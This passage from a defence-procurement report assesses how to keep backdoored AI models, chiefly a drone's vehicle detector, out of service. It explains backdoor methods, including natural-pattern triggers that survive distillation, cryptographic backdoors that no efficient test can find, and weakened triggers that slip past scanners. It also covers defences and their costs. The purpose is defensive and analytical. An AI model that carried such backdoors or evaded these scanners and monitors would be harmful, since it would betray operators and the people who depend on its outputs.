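An office can use distillation to keep some of the contractor's work without keeping the model's weights. Engineers start a new network, the student, from random weights and train it on clean images to imitate the delivered model, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's full set of scores (say 80% truck, 15% bus, 5% empty ground), which contain more information than a single label. The office needs clean images, but not the contractor's image collection. The teacher also has to process every image, which adds about a third to the computing if both networks are the same size.

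Distillation should remove the panel backdoor, because none of the clean images shows the panel and the student therefore never trains on the teacher's response to it. Lee and colleagues confirmed this for four familiar attacks, including the sticker attack of Gu and colleagues. They then designed a backdoor that does affect the teacher's outputs on clean images.

The attacker searches ordinary images for a pattern that already occurs in some of them and uses it as the trigger. One version uses the appearance of a tiny patch in the bottom right corner, and the other uses the broad arrangement of light and dark across the whole image. The attacker changes the labels of the 3% to 5% of training images that match the pattern most closely, leaves their pixels unchanged, and trains the teacher. During distillation, the teacher gives the attacker's label to images that naturally match the pattern,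 and the student learns to copy it. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by inserting the pattern into any image.

The table gives attack success rates before and after distillation on clean images, for two pairs of networks.

| Backdoor | Larger teacher → student | Smaller teacher → student |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker attack | 99.1% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 0.1% |
| Three other attacks with added patterns | 98–100% → under 1% | 96–100% → under 1% |
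| Natural pattern in the corner | 99.9% → 96.2% | 99.9% → 94.8% |
| Natural pattern of light and dark | 100% → 96.7% | 100% → 99.0% |

The new backdoor survived at rates above 96% in three of the four cases. It also passed into students with quite different architectures, at rates between 85% and 96%. When the researchers gave less weight to the teacher's answers and more to the true labels, the rate for the corner version fell to 53%, but the rate for the light-and-dark version stayed at 95%.

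The attack's success rate dropped to zero when the clean images included none from the class that the attacker wanted the model to choose. The drone office can't use that remedy because the attacker would want the model to answer "no vehicle", and a detector has to see plenty of empty ground to learn what a vehicle is.

An attacker would have trouble using this backdoor against a drone. Lee and colleagues inserted the patterns digitally into images for classifiers, without testing real objects or object detectors. A panel on a truck roof cannot easily control the light and shade of an entire aerial photograph, or stay in the corner of the frame. The attack also cut the larger teacher's ordinary accuracy from 76.7% to between 73.1% and 74.6%. Still, the result means that clean images alone don't make distillation safe. Training from random weights on correctly labeled images, with no teacher,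 would avoid this backdoor because nothing would teach the network the attacker's answer.

### Partition training

If some training images are bad, another method can limit how much damage each one does. The engineer divides the images into separate slices, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed the best-known version in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020).

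The slice each image goes into depends only on a hash of that image, so adding or removing one image doesn't move the others and affects at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two.

Suppose the office divides its million images among 250 models, 4,000 images each. A detector draws boxes, which are awkward to vote on, so each model instead decides what a small section of a photograph shows. For one section, 180 models answer "truck", 40 answer "empty ground" and 30 give other answers. The number of images an attacker would have to add or remove to erase the lead is

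(180 − 40) / 2 = 70.

The answer is still "truck" after 69 changes, but 70 could tie the vote at 110 to 110, and the answer would then be safe only if the tie-breaking rule favors "truck". Replacing one image with an edited copy counts as two changes, since it removes one file and adds another that may land in a different slice.

The guarantee also applies when the photographed truck carries the attacker's panel. If the vote on that photograph is 180 to 40 for "truck", and the attacker added or removed no more than 69 training images, the vote would also have been "truck" had the models been trained without his changes. This holds even if nobody recognizes the panel as a trigger.

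The guarantee covers only whether poisoning changed the answer, not whether the answer is right. If 180 models had answered "empty ground", the same arithmetic would show that up to 69 changes had not caused the error, but the drone would still miss the truck. The guarantee for a photograph of the truck without its panel also doesn't apply to a photograph with the panel. If 60 of the models contain the backdoor and all of them switch to "empty ground" when the panel appears, a lead of 180 to 40 shrinks to 120 to 100. If the odd-looking panel also confuses 15 of the other models, "empty ground" wins by 115 to 105. The office therefore has to count the votes again for every photograph.

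The dishonest labeler's 500 photographs exceed the limit, because even a unanimous vote of 250 models covers only about 125 changes. A guarantee against 500 would take at least 1,000 models, each trained on 1,000 images or fewer. In practice, the vote might withstand more changes than the guarantee covers. If the labeler's photographs were spread evenly, each slice would contain two, probably too few to plant a backdoor in any model. An attacker who knew the hashing rule could craft images to land in chosen slices, but a secret key in the hash would prevent that.

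Models trained on small slices of the data are weak. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the results for at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted images when the task was reading handwritten digits, but against only nine when it was classifying small color photographs of animals and vehicles. Aerial photographs are probably closer to the harder task, so a vote as lopsided as 180 to 40 may be rare.

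Training 250 models this way takes about as much computation as training one, because each image goes to only one model. Running them takes far more, because every photograph has to pass through all 250. A drone's computer couldn't do that, though a ground station could check selected images after the flight. Distilling the 250 models into one small enough for the drone would lose the guarantee, because a single bad image could then influence the only model left. Starting all 250 from the same pretrained model would improve their accuracy, but a backdoor in that model could change every model's vote.

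## Testing whether retraining removed a trigger

Whichever way the office retrains the drone's detector, it then has to decide whether the new version is safe to fly. It wants to measure the attack success rate, Pr[f(T(x)) = t], which is the probability that the detector f gives the attacker's chosen answer t when the trigger T is applied to a photograph x. The office has the detector and photographs, but it doesn't know T or t.

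Accuracy on ordinary images is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether a backdoor survived retraining. In the fine-tuning experiments of Choudhary and colleagues, accuracy recovered just as quickly in a network that kept its backdoor as in one that largely lost it. An office that estimated a 30% chance of a surviving backdoor should therefore keep that estimate after seeing the accuracy.

### Planting known triggers

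The office can instead test its retraining procedure. It plants triggers of its own in copies of the delivered detector, retrains the copies exactly as it plans to retrain the real one, and counts how many of the planted backdoors survive. For the drone, the test could go like this:

1. A tester designs 20 triggers, such as patterned panels, tarpaulins and painted shapes, and keeps them secret from the engineers who will do the retraining.
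2. For each trigger, the tester takes a fresh copy of the detector and trains it briefly on photographs that label trucks with that trigger as empty ground. The copy should then miss at least 90% of such trucks and otherwise perform normally.
3. The tester gives one more copy the same extra training with correct labels, to serve as a control.
4. The engineers retrain all 21 copies.
5. The tester shows each copy 200 new photographs of trucks with its trigger, shows the control the same photographs, and compares the misses.

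The control is necessary because an odd object on a roof can confuse a detector that has no backdoor. If the drone's control misses 10% of the trucks, it should miss about 20 out of 200, give or take 4. A copy that misses 60 still has its backdoor, while one that misses 24 may not. The tester should record every kind of wrong answer, because retraining can redirect a trigger to a different behavior.

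Each copy should contain only one planted trigger. Huang and colleagues found that backdoors planted together were harder to erase than single ones, so a copy with all 20 triggers could make the procedure look worse than it is. If the engineers fine-tune on staged photographs of trucks with assorted objects on their roofs, the tester has to use different objects, or the test will be too easy and make the procedure look better than it is.

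Suppose the retraining removes all 20 planted backdoors. If the procedure removes a share p of such backdoors, the chance of this result is p^20. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 86%.

The office can be fairly confident that its procedure removes at least 86% of backdoors like the ones it planted, but up to one in seven could still survive. The table gives this lower bound for other test results.

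| Backdoors planted | Backdoors removed | 95% lower bound on the removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
| 20 | 18 | 72% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 299 | 99% |

If planting a trigger takes about as much computing as fine-tuning on 10,000 images, planting one in a copy of the model and retraining that copy would cost $50. Twenty copies would cost $1,000 and 299 about $15,000, plus the tester's time. An office that plans to retrain from scratch needs a different test, because doing so discards the old weights and any trigger planted in them. The tester would have to slip mislabeled photographs into the image collection before the office inspects it. At $5,000 per training run, 20 such tests would cost $100,000.

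The method's main weakness is that an attacker does not choose a trigger at random from the tester's list. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, 15 of the 115 original backdoors remained fully intact after the defender planted its own, and all 15 had triggers of a different type from the defender's. In another experiment, the researchers put several backdoors in one model and trained away one whose trigger they knew. The success rate of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases, so about one in eight survived. That training also targeted a known trigger, whereas the office has to retrain without knowing the trigger.

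The tester should therefore plant several kinds of backdoor, including some made by editing the weights and some designed to survive fine-tuning. But this leaves fewer backdoors of each kind to test. If retraining removes all five of one kind, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the removal rate for that kind is only 55%.

A planted backdoor is also newer than the attacker's, which the detector may have learned over 40 passes through the images, and retraining may remove newer backdoors more easily. Training a few copies from scratch on poisoned images would show whether this matters. If 12 of the 20 planted backdoors survive, however, the office knows that its procedure is inadequate, whatever the real trigger looks like.

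### Trigger reconstruction and the TrojAI results

A scanner checks the retrained detector itself for an unknown trigger. From 2020, TrojAI developed scanners through a series of competitions. Research teams submitted their software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on two main approaches. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when developers have many similar clean and backdoored models to learn from.

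The other approach, trigger reconstruction, was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. The scanner starts with an arbitrary pattern, adds it to clean images and adjusts it step by step to push the model toward a wrong answer. If one small pattern produces the same wrong answer on most images, the model may have a backdoor.

Object detectors make the search much larger because they consider many possible boxes in each image. Older scanners took 50 hours on average to check one model, but the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, first picks the pairs of object classes most likely to be involved. It then optimizes a patch while narrowing the search to the boxes that respond most strongly, and finishes in a few hundred seconds.

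The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction in selected rounds. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Models scanned | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds in 2020 and 2021 | 0.91–0.93 |
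| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 |
| Classifiers of network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 |

The results for object detectors are good, but backdoors would be much rarer among the models a program office buys than among those in the competitions. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of backdoored detectors and 10% of clean ones, and one detector in 100 has a backdoor. Among 1,000 detectors, it would flag 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. An alarm would justify examining a detector more closely, but not rejecting it.

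Some false alarms come from natural weaknesses, because even honestly trained object detectors give the wrong answer more than half the time when shown certain patches. ODSCAN's reconstructions of real triggers often work only 50% to 70% of the time, so it also compares the model's confidence in each box to distinguish real triggers from natural weaknesses.

Scanners can also fit one competition round too closely. Many image scanners that had done well in their own round did poorly when the evaluators ran them on models from another, although some teams' later scanners worked more broadly.

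For an office that has just retrained a model, the most worrying result is that scanners can miss weakened backdoors. Four scanners had perfect scores on the 2024 language models, whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scanners did little better than guessing in the worst case. The problem isn't universal, since weaker triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 in an earlier round with models that answer questions. But if fine-tuning cuts the panel's success rate from 90% to 40%, a scanner that flagged the detector before may pass it afterwards, even though the backdoor is still there.

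Perfect scores on language models also seem at odds with the program's final report, which calls large language models an unsolved "security crisis". The winning scanner reconstructs the attacker's target text, which was possible because the test backdoors produced fixed sentences. Reese and colleagues are concerned about triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, and about models larger than those they tested.

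When reconstruction succeeds, it solves the office's original problem by supplying an estimate of T. Engineers can print the pattern, fix it to a truck and measure how often the detector misses the truck. They can also train the detector on correctly labeled images that contain the pattern. In TrojAI's work on language tasks, using reconstructed triggers to remove backdoors cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

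### False alarms from a weight-based detector

A newer detector, Watch the Weights, compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. It reduces the difference between their weights to a few main directions of change, then uses clean examples to learn how strongly the model's internal activity normally lines up with those directions. When the model is in use, the detector flags any input that produces activity outside that range.

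Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their backdoored agents in 2025. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so an operator would learn almost nothing from an alarm.

The researchers blame the clean examples used to set the normal range. For customer service, these were mostly general examples of software use, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal. A drone's detector could have the same problem if the office set the range with summer photographs and the drone then flew over snow. Examples that match the mission more closely might help, though the researchers did not have an ideal set to test. The method also requires the starting model's weights, which is another reason to have the contractor deliver the exact pretrained file.

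### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which includes practically any test that someone could run on a large model. The paper describes two kinds of construction with different guarantees.

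The first works on any model and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature, and changes the answer if they do. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model that approves loans, and the attacker sells customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The component checks signatures with a public key, and the attacker keeps the private key needed to create them. Even a tester who can run both the original and the backdoored model on any inputs can't find one on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature. This guarantee assumes that the tester only runs the model, and someone who examines the weights might notice the extra component.

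The second kind withstands inspection of the weights and even the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proof covers two simple types of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and that it is hard to find a group of mutually linked points hidden in a large random network. Researchers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

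This second proof does not cover the drone's detector, which has many layers of trained weights. Two later proofs come closer, one by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa for a large class of deep networks and one by Choudhary and colleagues for pretrained image classifiers. The guarantee for pretrained classifiers gets stronger as the network's layers get wider, but it gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

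Scanning can still be useful despite these theorems. They show that a skilled attacker who controls training or the finished weights could escape a scanner, but a labeler who mislabels 500 photographs has no such control. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. A signature hidden in the finest details of an image would also be hard to deliver from a truck roof through a moving camera, though easier to use against software that receives files directly.

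The theorems also don't rule out evidence from outside the model, such as a hash that no longer matches because someone edited the weights. Tampering with the random numbers used in training is harder to catch this way, because an office that repeats the training with the contractor's random seed would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers. The drone office could do this at almost no cost by choosing the seed itself and checking that the training run used it.

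Fine-tuning may not remove the first kind of backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that it can persist through further training. It is an open question whether the second kind can also persist.

### Repeating the acceptance tests

Retraining changes how the detector treats ordinary images as well as images with the trigger. The original acceptance results are for the model before retraining, so the office has to run the tests again.

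Retraining can have only a modest effect on a model's ordinary performance. When Huang and colleagues trained away their planted backdoors by teaching agents to carry on with the user's task, success at ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. Harsher methods can do serious damage, even to a clean model. In one TrojAI comparison, pruning the weights of image classifiers that had never had a backdoor left them with 51% accuracy.

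TrojAI combined removal and accuracy in a single score:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

If retraining lowers the panel's success rate from 90% to 40% and the detector's accuracy from 90% to 88%, fidelity is 0.56 × 0.98 ≈ 0.54. The office can calculate this only for planted triggers. It should look at the two factors separately, because a fidelity of 0.9 could mean either that a tenth of the backdoor's effect remains or that retraining removed the whole backdoor and a tenth of the detector's accuracy.

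The total number of misses can also stay the same while the detector misses different vehicles. Suppose the old and new detectors each miss 300 of 3,000 vehicles. The new one might find 80 that the old one missed and miss 80 that the old one found, including 60 fuel tankers. Testers can discover this by running both detectors on the same images and examining every disagreement. They also need enough images of each important vehicle type. With separate samples of 100 tankers for each detector, a drop from 90% found to 80% would be only about twice the expected random variation.

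The second test needs new images if the engineers used the first set to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop training, because they may have fitted the detector to those images. At 50 cents per image, labeling 3,000 new ones would cost $1,500, and collecting them could require more flights. If an integrator compresses the retrained weights, the testers should run the test on the compressed version, because compression can change the detector's outputs again.

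## Choosing a combination of measures

Few program offices can afford every measure, and no single measure covers all four entry points. In the table, "stops" means that the measure defeats a backdoor from that entry point unless the attacker also defeats the measure, for example by stealing a signing key. "Reduces" means that it works in some cases. The table has no row for contract rights because they do not themselves remove backdoors.

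| Measure | Training data and labels | Pretrained model | Developer's training process | Weights altered after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Reduces: the office can find and recall models built on a dataset that someone has reported | Reduces: a hash identifies a copy that someone has reported | No effect: a dishonest engineer leaves his additions off the list | No effect: someone still has to compare the file with the recorded hash |
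| Chain of custody for the images | Reduces: exposes later additions and edits, but not poison in the first manifest | No effect: the publisher's data lies outside the records | Reduces: exposes unlisted images, if someone else runs the check | No effect: the records cover images, not weights |
| Signature check on the weights | No effect: the contractor signs a poisoned model in good faith | Reduces: exposes a swapped download, but not a model that its publisher poisoned | No effect: the engineer signs his altered model | Stops: the altered file fails the check |
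| Exact repeat of the training run | No effect: the same images produce the same backdoor | No effect: the repeat starts from the same file | Stops: undeclared changes produce different weights | Stops: the delivered file does not match |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Reduces: correct labels may weaken the link to the trigger | Reduces: may weaken a backdoor, but can also activate a dormant one | Reduces: a skilled engineer can build a backdoor to persist | Reduces: results ranged from full removal to none |
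| Retraining from scratch | No effect on the same images; reduces if the office inspects them first | Stops: training starts from random weights | Stops, if the office uses its own code and staff | Stops: the office discards the file |
| Scanning for triggers | Reduces: finds many simple patterns | Reduces: some poisoned models pass as clean | Reduces: a skilled trainer can evade the scanner | Reduces: careful edits can evade the scanner |

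Nothing in the first column stops poisoned training data. Fine-tuning and scanning help against all four entry points, but the office can't measure how well either has worked on a trigger it doesn't know.

### Measures that depend on others

Retraining from scratch depends most on the other measures, because training images can reintroduce a backdoor if nobody checked their custody. Fine-tuning requires the delivered weights, permission to change them, and clean images with their own custody record. Repeating the original training exactly is possible only if the contractor chose repeatable training software at the start.

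One missing right can therefore rule out several measures. If the image supplier refuses to release its collection on any terms, the office cannot inspect the images independently, repeat the original training exactly, or retrain on the full set.

Congress may make some of these negotiations easier. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate defense bills both make government purpose rights the default. The Senate version defines them more narrowly and does not address how they pass down to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. The drone's images come from such a supplier, so the office might still have to negotiate for them separately.

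Any step that changes the weights makes earlier tests out of date. The office should therefore check the contractor's signature first, then fine-tune and compress the detector, and only then scan it, run the acceptance test and sign the result.

### An illustrative calculation

Nobody knows how likely a purchased military model is to contain a backdoor, so all the figures below are assumptions. Suppose the chance is 1%, with 40% of this risk coming from training data, 30% from the pretrained model, 20% from the training process and 10% from altered weights. Suppose also that custody checks remove half of the risk from training data, signatures remove 90% of the risk from altered weights, and fine-tuning then removes half of the remaining risk.

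| Entry point | At the start | After custody checks and signatures | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Pretrained model | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Training process | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Altered weights | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Total | 1.00% | 0.71% | about 0.36% |

With P for the starting chance and c, s and f for the shares that custody checks, signatures and fine-tuning remove, the formula is

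remaining chance = P × [0.4 × (1 − c) + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − s)] × (1 − f).

If a backdoor's maker built it to survive retraining, f is zero and the chance stays at 0.71%. The formula also treats a backdoor as either fully removed or fully intact, whereas fine-tuning often leaves it in place but makes it less reliable. It counts custody checks as no protection against a dishonest engineer, who might bypass them.

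The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Remaining chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36% |
| Starting chance of 0.1%, or of 10% | 0.04%, or 3.6% |
| Fine-tuning removes nine tenths, or nothing | 0.07%, or 0.71% |
| Custody checks remove nine tenths of the data share, or nothing | 0.28%, or 0.46% |
| Signatures work perfectly, or the depot never checks them | 0.35%, or 0.40% |
| An exact repeat removes nine tenths of the training-process share | 0.27% |
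| The contractor starts from random weights instead of the public model | 0.21% |

The starting chance of a hidden trigger matters most, but the office has little control over it. Of the measures, fine-tuning makes the biggest difference, and its effect is the hardest to predict. Signatures seem to matter little because the estimate assumes that only a tenth of the risk comes from altered weights. If the office mainly fears an intruder and assigns 70% of the risk to altered weights and 10% to each of the other sources, the full combination leaves a 0.16% chance of a trigger. Skipping the signature check would triple that to 0.48%.

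Retraining from scratch on the supplier's unchecked images, with the government's own code and staff, would leave all of the risk that comes from the data, 0.40%. That is slightly more than the 0.36% left by the three cheaper measures, and retraining would cost about $195,000 even without new labels. With custody checks, retraining leaves 0.20%. It helps most against a backdoor built to persist in the weights, where retraining with custody checks still leaves 0.20% and the cheaper combination leaves 0.71%.

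The shares are probably not independent either. An attacker who can tamper with the contractor's training run can probably also make the backdoor resist fine-tuning. If fine-tuning halves only the shares from training data and the pretrained model, the total is 0.46%.

### Three purchases

The best order in which to fund these measures depends on what the office can obtain. The table compares the drone's detector, an open-weight language model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the office adapts itself, and a frontier model that the office can use only through the vendor's service.

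| Priority | Drone's detector | Open-weight language model | Frontier model as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract terms for weights, images, code and repeatable training | A publisher that documents its data and earlier models | Limits on the model's data and actions |
| 2 | Signature checks, and hashed manifests before and after labeling | A hash or signature check, and a stored copy | A fixed version, notice of changes and audit rights |
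| 3 | Staged photographs, fine-tuning and planted-trigger tests | Custody of the office's own training examples | A second vendor, ready for use |
| 4 | An exact repeat of the training run | Limits on tools and network access | The office's own tests for every new version |
| 5 | Retraining from scratch on inspected images | Scanning and planted-trigger tests | Signed records of training, if the vendor will provide them |

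For the detector, the contract terms come first because the office can get them only before it signs. The exact repeat ranks below fine-tuning because it helps only against tampering at the contractor, but it is still worth the roughly $5,000 in computing. The office should save retraining for when the records have serious gaps or a test has found something suspicious.

An open-weight model has no seller that the office can question. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, so more offices may obtain models this way. Courtney warns that some popular public models have licenses incompatible with government use, such as one that forbids commercial purposes. The office should check the license before it spends money adapting the model.

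Most of the risk comes from the pretrained model, which another organization has already trained. If that model accounts for 80% of the risk, custody checks on the office's own training examples and signatures on its finished model file can remove at most the other 20%. The choice of the pretrained model's publisher therefore matters more than any later check. The office's own examples still need custody records, because a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a trigger.

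With a frontier service, the office has no weights to scan or fine-tune. On August 31, 2026, the Department launched military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, both are accredited at Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle controlled unclassified information. That level concerns how well the hosting environment protects data, so it provides no evidence about how the vendor trained the model.

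An office negotiating with a vendor can cite the White House's memorandum when it asks for a fixed version and notice of changes. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. But no clause can establish that a model has no backdoor, so an office could meet the requirement for vendors on paper and still fail to meet it for adversaries.

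Congress is also considering more oversight of these vendors. An October proposal would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

A second vendor lets the office switch if someone discovers a backdoor in the first model. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was "pretty confident" that the military could replace Anthropic's Claude within the six months President Trump had allowed. He argued that the four frontier models were proving largely interchangeable (Breaking Defense, 2026). In late August a federal judge ruled that the Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

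Six months is far too long to wait after discovering a trigger, so the second service needs to be authorized in advance. The Department of War's January strategy helps by requiring modular designs with documented interfaces, which make it easier to swap one model for another. However, models from two vendors could still respond to the same trigger if both were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

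### The 30-day directive

The same strategy sets a 30-day target for deploying newly released models and directs the Department's chief AI office to set up a delivery schedule with vendors to meet it. War on the Rocks notes that the strategy left the method to later guidance.

The rule fits frontier models and, less exactly, open-weight models. The drone's detector has no public release from which to count the rule's time period, but an office under pressure might apply the same schedule to it anyway.

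Deployment has been slower in practice. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, the Department announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. The military version became available 203 days later. Neither account attributes the wait to security checks, so contract talks or engineering may explain much of it.

For the detector, the measures would take roughly this long. The figures for fine-tuning, planted triggers and new acceptance tests are guesses.

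| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Checking the signature | Seconds |
| Scanning for triggers | Minutes to hours |
| Repeating the training run | A little over a day on 64 GPUs |
| Inspecting 12,000 random images | 33 working hours for one person |
| Fine-tuning, including a check of 10,000 clean images | One week |
| Testing the procedure with 20 planted triggers | One week |
| Running new acceptance tests | One to four weeks, depending on flights |
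| Retraining from scratch | Three months |
| Getting permission to run on a military network | Three to six months |

An office with its clean images ready could finish everything except retraining and the network permission in about 30 days. If it did the work while waiting for that permission, the measures would add no delay.

This may change as the Department speeds up its approvals. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that the Department is testing AI agents that would automate some of the paperwork for network permissions. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models on the Department's shared platforms. The January strategy also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which would seem to include a policy on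 custody records or signatures. If permission takes 30 days or less, checking for triggers will become the step that delays a model, and officials will feel pressure to drop it.

Courtney proposes three review speeds. Chatbots and other administrative tools would get automated certification within 72 hours. Models that support missions, such as aids for intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would need a full evaluation. This is better than a single deadline, but the tiers depend on a model's purpose, and the damage from a hidden trigger also depends on what the model can access. An administrative agent that can read personnel files and send email might be certified within 72 hours and then leak the files when the trigger appears.

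### The case for speed and the case against

The Department's strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race, and that the choice between speed and responsible use is a false one.

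Simple arithmetic supports the case for speed better than either statement. Suppose the new detector finds 90% of vehicles and the old one 85%, and the drones photograph 1,000 vehicles a month. If fine-tuning and retesting delay the new detector by a month, the drones miss 50 vehicles that they would have found. Suppose also that an enemy with a backdoor would use it to hide 450 vehicles. Reducing the chance of a backdoor from 0.71% to 0.355% then saves

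0.00355 × 450 ≈ 1.6 vehicles on average.

By this count, waiting does about 30 times more harm than good. The old detector, which stays in use during the wait, may also have a backdoor.

The count gives every missed vehicle equal weight, but an enemy would choose which ones to hide. Ordinary misses are scattered across a month and include many unimportant trucks. A backdoor could hide missile launchers on the morning of an attack from every drone that carries the same detector. The delay is worthwhile if each vehicle hidden this way matters more than about 30 ordinary misses, and a commander defending a base could reasonably judge that it does.

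Frequent updates also add up. If the Department installed a new model every month and each had an independent 0.71% chance of a backdoor, the chance of receiving at least one in a year would be

1 − (1 − 0.0071)^12 ≈ 8%.

The true figure would be lower because successive versions share data and code, so they tend to be clean or compromised together.

Other critics object to sacrificing testing for speed. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, criticized a defense bill for rolling back requirements to test whether contractors can deliver what they promise. War on the Rocks argues that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, not on fielding the most advanced system first. If that is right, a few weeks of checks would do little to hurt a military's competitive position. Courtney adds that neither the strategy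 nor the 2026 defense act includes deliberate attacks on a model in its operational testing, so a system could pass and still be vulnerable.

Waiting makes a model safer only if the office uses the time for a measure that works on that model. A month's delay is worthwhile for the detector, especially if the office is waiting for network permission anyway. For a frontier service, a month's delay would allow little beyond more ordinary testing, so the office would do better to start sooner and restrict what the model may do.

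### Limits on use

Restrictions can reduce the damage from a backdoor without the vendor's cooperation, though they don't make a backdoor less likely. The first restriction is to limit the tasks a model is used for. The Department intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy, unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. A trigger in a model limited to that work could still corrupt a supply plan but could not hide a convoy from a drone.

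An office can also restrict what an agent is able to do. If the agent's computer blocks all outside addresses except an approved few, a backdoor that sends files to an attacker's server will fail even if it is triggered. The attacker might get around this by having the agent put the information in an ordinary email, so the office should block or review outgoing emails too. These controls are cheap and also protect against ordinary mistakes.

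The Department has already adopted a rule of this kind for software. Its guidance, which took effect on September 8, treats AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. This review could catch a flaw that a coding model inserts in response to its trigger, provided the reviewer recognizes it.

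Human approval works less well for the drone. A person who reviews the detector's reports can reject a false one, but the backdoor makes trucks disappear from the reports, so the reviewer has nothing to question. Someone would have to look at photographs that the detector marked as empty. If analysts check a random 5% of them and a column appears in 30, they have a

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

chance of seeing at least one. They might see it only after the column has passed. A radar, or a second detector built from different images and a different pretrained model, could give a warning sooner. The office would have to accept more false alarms, since every disagreement between the two needs someone's attention.

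The Department may come to rely less on human approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Monitoring gives a person less time than approval does to notice that a model has behaved strangely. Until the office has tested the drone's detector for triggers, it should not treat the absence of a detection as proof that a road is empty, or let another system act on that result automatically.
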